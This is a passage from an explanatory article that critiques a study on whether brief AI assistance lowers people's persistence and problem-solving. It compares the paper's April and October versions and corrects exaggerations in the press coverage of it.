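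Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates two questions about people who use AI to check facts. One is how much the tool helps while they have it, and the other is how using it earlier affects what they can do without it. The same distinction works for motivation. Here are some invented ratings of interest in coursework, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Average interest |
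|---|---|
| Students who have used AI for months and still have it | 5.2 |
| Students who have used AI for months and then lose it | 4.2 |
| Students who never had AI | 4.5 |

Students who are used to the AI score one point higher when they have it than when they don't (5.2 against 4.2). Without it, they score 0.3 points lower than students who haven't used it (4.2 against 4.5), so past use lowers their score once the AI is gone. A study that only compares students who have the AI with students who haven't used it would find a gain of 0.7 points and miss this drop. The Liu study compared the skip rates of people who had lost access to AI after ten minutes of use with those of people who hadn't used it.

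Both effects have plausible causes. An assistant that explains an error can save a student an hour of frustration, and quick progress is pleasant. Without the assistant, she has to face that frustration again, with less practice at getting through it. In short experiments on office tasks, people's interest fell when they returned to working alone. But none of these longer studies measured students' interest after months of AI use and again after they lost access to it.

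### When the answer is always available

AI might also change people's motivation even when they don't use it. For *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, Tran, Harper and Price (2026) interviewed 13 engineering students near the end of an introductory programming course. The course allowed some uses of AI and provided its own assistant, but banned students from using AI to generate whole solutions.

Tran and colleagues asked separately about the things that psychologists think affect whether effort seems worthwhile. These include enjoying the task, expecting to succeed, finding the skill useful, and having to give up time and other activities. Students talked most consistently about what they had to give up. One who found coding exciting said that spending hours on something AI could do in seconds was "kind of demoralizing". The assignment was no harder than before and she still enjoyed it, but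 now she could see how much time she was giving up.

Other students compared themselves with classmates. One resented that people who used AI could get better grades for less work, and said this made her want to use it too. Another said he would feel much more motivated to use AI if he thought 90% of the class did, but not if he thought half did.

AI could make programming both more and less rewarding for the same student. One first-time programmer said AI made the work more enjoyable by making it easier, but that she felt less accomplished afterwards and would probably fail the course without it. She asked herself, "Do I know this, or is it just AI doing it for me?"

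Twelve of the 13 students said they valued learning through effort but also felt tempted to let AI do the work. Seven of them kept their AI use within limits they were comfortable with, often by making rules. One student, for example, used AI only to check his work after trying his best. The other five used it in ways they thought conflicted with their values. Most of the heavier users were new to programming, so they may have used AI more because they needed more help, not because they had less willpower.

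Tran and colleagues can't say how common any of this is. Students volunteered for the interviews in return for a little extra credit, and before the main questions they watched a one-minute video of AI writing code. People who have just watched such a video are more likely to say that AI has affected their motivation.

If the interviews are right, though, experiments like the Liu study may miss part of the effect. The control group presumably also knew what chatbots could do, and comparing two groups can't reveal an effect that both share.

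Strömberg and colleagues have some indirect evidence on whether classmates' AI use discourages students who don't use it. If it does, those students' exam scores should fall as more of the class takes up AI. The researchers found no significant relationship between the two. But the comparison includes only students who never used AI during the study, so it leaves out anyone who became discouraged and then started using it.

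## How the claim changed between the preprint, the conference paper and the headlines

Participants spent about 15 minutes on the Liu study, but much of the public discussion was about the effects of months or years of AI use. That emphasis came partly from journalists and partly from the paper itself. Liu and colleagues released the second version on 7 April 2026 and the sixth on 13 October, four days after the conference ended. Both versions report the same experiments, but they claim less in the sixth.

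### The April and October versions

| | April (version 2) | October (version 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | a sentence in the abstract about effects after about ten minutes | no such sentence in the abstract |
| Size of the harm | AI help "comes at a heavy cognitive cost" | AI help "can come at a cognitive cost" |
| Earlier research | first large-scale causal evidence | credit to earlier trials |
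| Advice to readers | a paragraph on limitations | the same, and a warning against broad interpretation ("We urge caution") |
| Controls analysed in Experiment 1 | 122 | 120 |
| Solve rates in Experiment 1 (AI, control) | 0.57, 0.73 | 0.57, 0.74 |
| Cohen's d for solve rate in Experiment 1 | −0.42 | −0.45 |
| Cohen's d for skip rate in Experiment 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

"Can come at a cognitive cost" fits the results much better than the April wording. The combined fall in solve rate in the two fairer experiments is hard to call "heavy" because it was small by the usual convention (d = −0.24). Most people who lost the AI also still attempted every problem.

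The claim to be first was also hard to defend, at least for performance. In April, Liu and colleagues described the existing evidence as "largely correlational", although they cited the randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students in Turkey. The office-task experiments from Zhejiang University were also randomised and had about three times as many participants as the Liu study. The claim is more reasonable for persistence, because neither of those teams counted how often people gave up.

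Liu and colleagues kept other strong claims when they revised the paper. The title still states without qualification that AI assistance "reduces persistence". In the October abstract, they still write that people without AI "are more likely to give up", although the difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the largest experiment. The project's website also still has the April version's phrase "heavy cognitive cost" and its claim about ten minutes.

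The wording became more cautious, but the estimated effects in Experiment 1 became slightly larger. The control group lost two more people, raising its exclusion rate from 25% (the figure in Health Nerd) to 26%. With the October figures, the average d across all three experiments is 0.20 for skipping and −0.30 for the solve rate, instead of 0.19 and −0.29. These changes are too small to matter, and the exclusion rule biases both versions.

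The authors could have softened the wording in response to reviewers or outside critics, or because they reconsidered it themselves. Comparing the two texts can't show which.

### What the headlines added

Wired's headline, as Health Nerd quotes it, was that using AI for ten minutes "Might Make You Lazy and Dumb". "Might" is a fair hedge, but "dumb" suggests a lasting loss of intelligence, whereas the participants did worse on three problems immediately after losing an assistant. "Lazy" suggests a character trait, but the closest thing the researchers measured was how often people pressed "skip" when they could do so without penalty.

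Other outlets left out the "might". Desmarais (2026) wrote in the Euronews article *Using AI for basic tasks damages a person's intellect* that the damage takes "just 10 minutes". Fast Company's headline said that AI "impairs brain performance", though the study included no brain scans. Desmarais also presented as a finding the researchers' hypothesis that people give up because they expect immediate answers.

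Engadget reported that ten minutes of AI made people "dependent" and led to "burnout" once it was gone. The researchers didn't measure dependence or burnout. Participants couldn't ask for the assistant during the test phase, and nobody asked whether they wanted it back. Skipping a few fraction problems is not evidence of burnout. Engadget also said the study followed people who use AI for tasks like writing and coding, but Liu and colleagues mention those tasks only as examples of what people use chatbots for.

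Harrison Dupré writes in *AI Use Appears to Have a “Boiling Frog” Effect on Human Cognition*, Futurism's interview with study co-author Rachit Dubey, that participants lost the assistant "halfway through" the first experiment. Engadget repeats this. Participants lost it after 12 of the 15 problems, so the mistake makes the unaided part sound much longer than three problems.

Both articles make a more serious error when they say that persistence fell again in the second, larger experiment. The small difference in skipping there could easily be due to chance. The journalists could have got this impression from Liu and colleagues, who say on their website that Experiment 2 "replicated the core effects" and then give only the solve rates. They also list as a key finding that participants were "significantly more likely to give up". The Decoder correctly reported that the difference in skipping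 in Experiment 2 was not statistically significant.

Fast Company took its figures for solved and skipped problems from the experiment with the flawed exclusions. Cramer reports that the AI group's solve rate was about 20% lower than the control group's and that the AI group skipped problems twice as often. In Experiment 2, the AI group's solve rate was only about 8% lower. Cramer doesn't mention Experiment 2 separately, although the article's figure for how many people asked for direct answers comes from it.

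Live Science published its story almost two weeks after the revised version appeared, but the headline still said that ten minutes is "all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation". The article's first sentence is much closer to the results. It says that people who rely on AI for simple problems do worse at similar tasks, and are more likely to give up on them, when they lose the AI.

The next day, Live Science ran a poll telling readers that people who rely on AI for basic tasks "became less motivated over time" and asking whether they agreed. But the researchers compared two groups in a single session and didn't follow anyone over time.

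The poll can't fill that gap, whatever its results. Its voters chose to take part, and they had just read that a study had found AI to be bad for motivation. The poll also presented becoming less motivated, "dumber" or more efficient as alternatives, but someone who writes reports twice as fast with a chatbot and dreads writing one without it could truthfully choose two.

### What "ten minutes" means

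Ten minutes is a reasonable estimate of how long people had the assistant, at least in the fraction experiments. Whole sessions took about 13, 15 and 13 minutes in the three experiments. If the problems all took equally long and filled the whole session, the learning phase would have lasted about 10 minutes in each fraction experiment and 7 in the reading experiment.

But having access to an assistant for ten minutes doesn't mean using it for that long. Someone who typed "answer?" a few times may have used it for well under a minute in total, and about 12% of the AI group in Experiment 2 said they hadn't used it at all.

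The Decoder writes that 10 to 15 minutes with an assistant "is enough" to weaken persistence and problem-solving. The researchers did find an effect after a session of about that length, but they didn't show that ten minutes is a threshold. Within each experiment, everyone in the AI group had the assistant for the same number of problems, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a shorter session would have had the same effect or a longer one would have had a larger effect.

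To look for a threshold, researchers could randomly assign people to 2, 10 or 30 minutes with the assistant. Each group would need its own controls who practised for the same time without AI. Otherwise, the 30-minute group might do worse than controls simply because it had missed more practice than the 2-minute group.

"Ten minutes" also describes how long people had the AI, not how long the effect lasts. Participants took the test right after losing access to the assistant, so an effect that fades within an hour would have produced the same results as one that lasts for weeks.

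### The authors' warnings about years of use

Liu and colleagues nevertheless warn of a long-term danger, which they compare to the "boiling frog", the story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water because it never notices the change. They argue that handing one task to a chatbot feels harmless, and that the harm becomes obvious only once it is hard to undo. They support the comparison with research on how people perceive climate change, including a study by Liu, Dubey and two others.

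According to the study, if sustained AI use erodes motivation and persistence, the harm will build up year after year and be "difficult to reverse" once people notice it. Harrison Dupré quotes the whole sentence. Engadget quotes it without the "if", which turns a conditional warning into a claim that sustained AI use does erode motivation.

In their discussion of limitations, Liu and colleagues say that whether the effects "accumulate or attenuate with prolonged daily use remains an open question", and that they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days. Both statements were already in the April version, so journalists who wrote about the preprint could have read them.

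Suppose a student does 6 percentage points worse on unaided problems right after each chatbot session, which is about the gap in Experiment 2. After a year of daily sessions, that loss might grow to 20 points. It might instead stay at 6 points each time and disappear by the next morning, or shrink as she gets used to switching between working with and without the chatbot. The Liu study doesn't show which would happen. The school records from China are better evidence that harm accumulates, because exam losses there grew for about six months, but they don't show whether students became less willing to try.

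The April version also contained stronger warnings. Desmarais quotes a sentence, later cut, warning that a whole generation might no longer be inclined to "struggle productively" without technology to help them. That version also described the work as "cognitive evidence" for gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence over society bit by bit as AI systems take over what they used to do. That is a very large conclusion to draw from three unaided problems, since even a lasting loss of persistence in individuals would be only one step towards disempowerment.

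Their concern about schools has a more direct argument. A child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, while an adult can leave fractions to a calculator. This is a good reason to study children, but the participants were adults on Prolific, most of whom had presumably learned fractions years earlier. Copying answers for ten minutes could matter more to a child learning the method for the first time, but the experiments didn't test this.

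Liu and colleagues add that students with fewer academic resources "may be most vulnerable", but their data offer little support for this. In Experiment 2, the AI lowered the solve rate by about 7 percentage points among people with perfect pretests and 6 points in the whole sample, so weaker participants don't seem to have lost more. However, the pretest was three easy fraction problems, which are a poor guide to someone's schooling. In the email experiment in Argentina, less-educated people who had used AI did slightly better afterwards than those who hadn't.

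Dubey went further in the Futurism interview. He worried that reliance on chatbots could become like an addiction, and said that schools should think carefully before "blindly" adding them to their programmes. His greatest concern was that people who hand over too much of their thinking "will not know what they're capable of". The experiments didn't measure addiction or people's beliefs about their own abilities, and other researchers' results on confidence are mixed.

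Harrison Dupré says the team hopes to run longer experiments. According to the paper, these would need to follow the same people over multiple sessions and repeatedly measure how well they work alone and how soon they give up.
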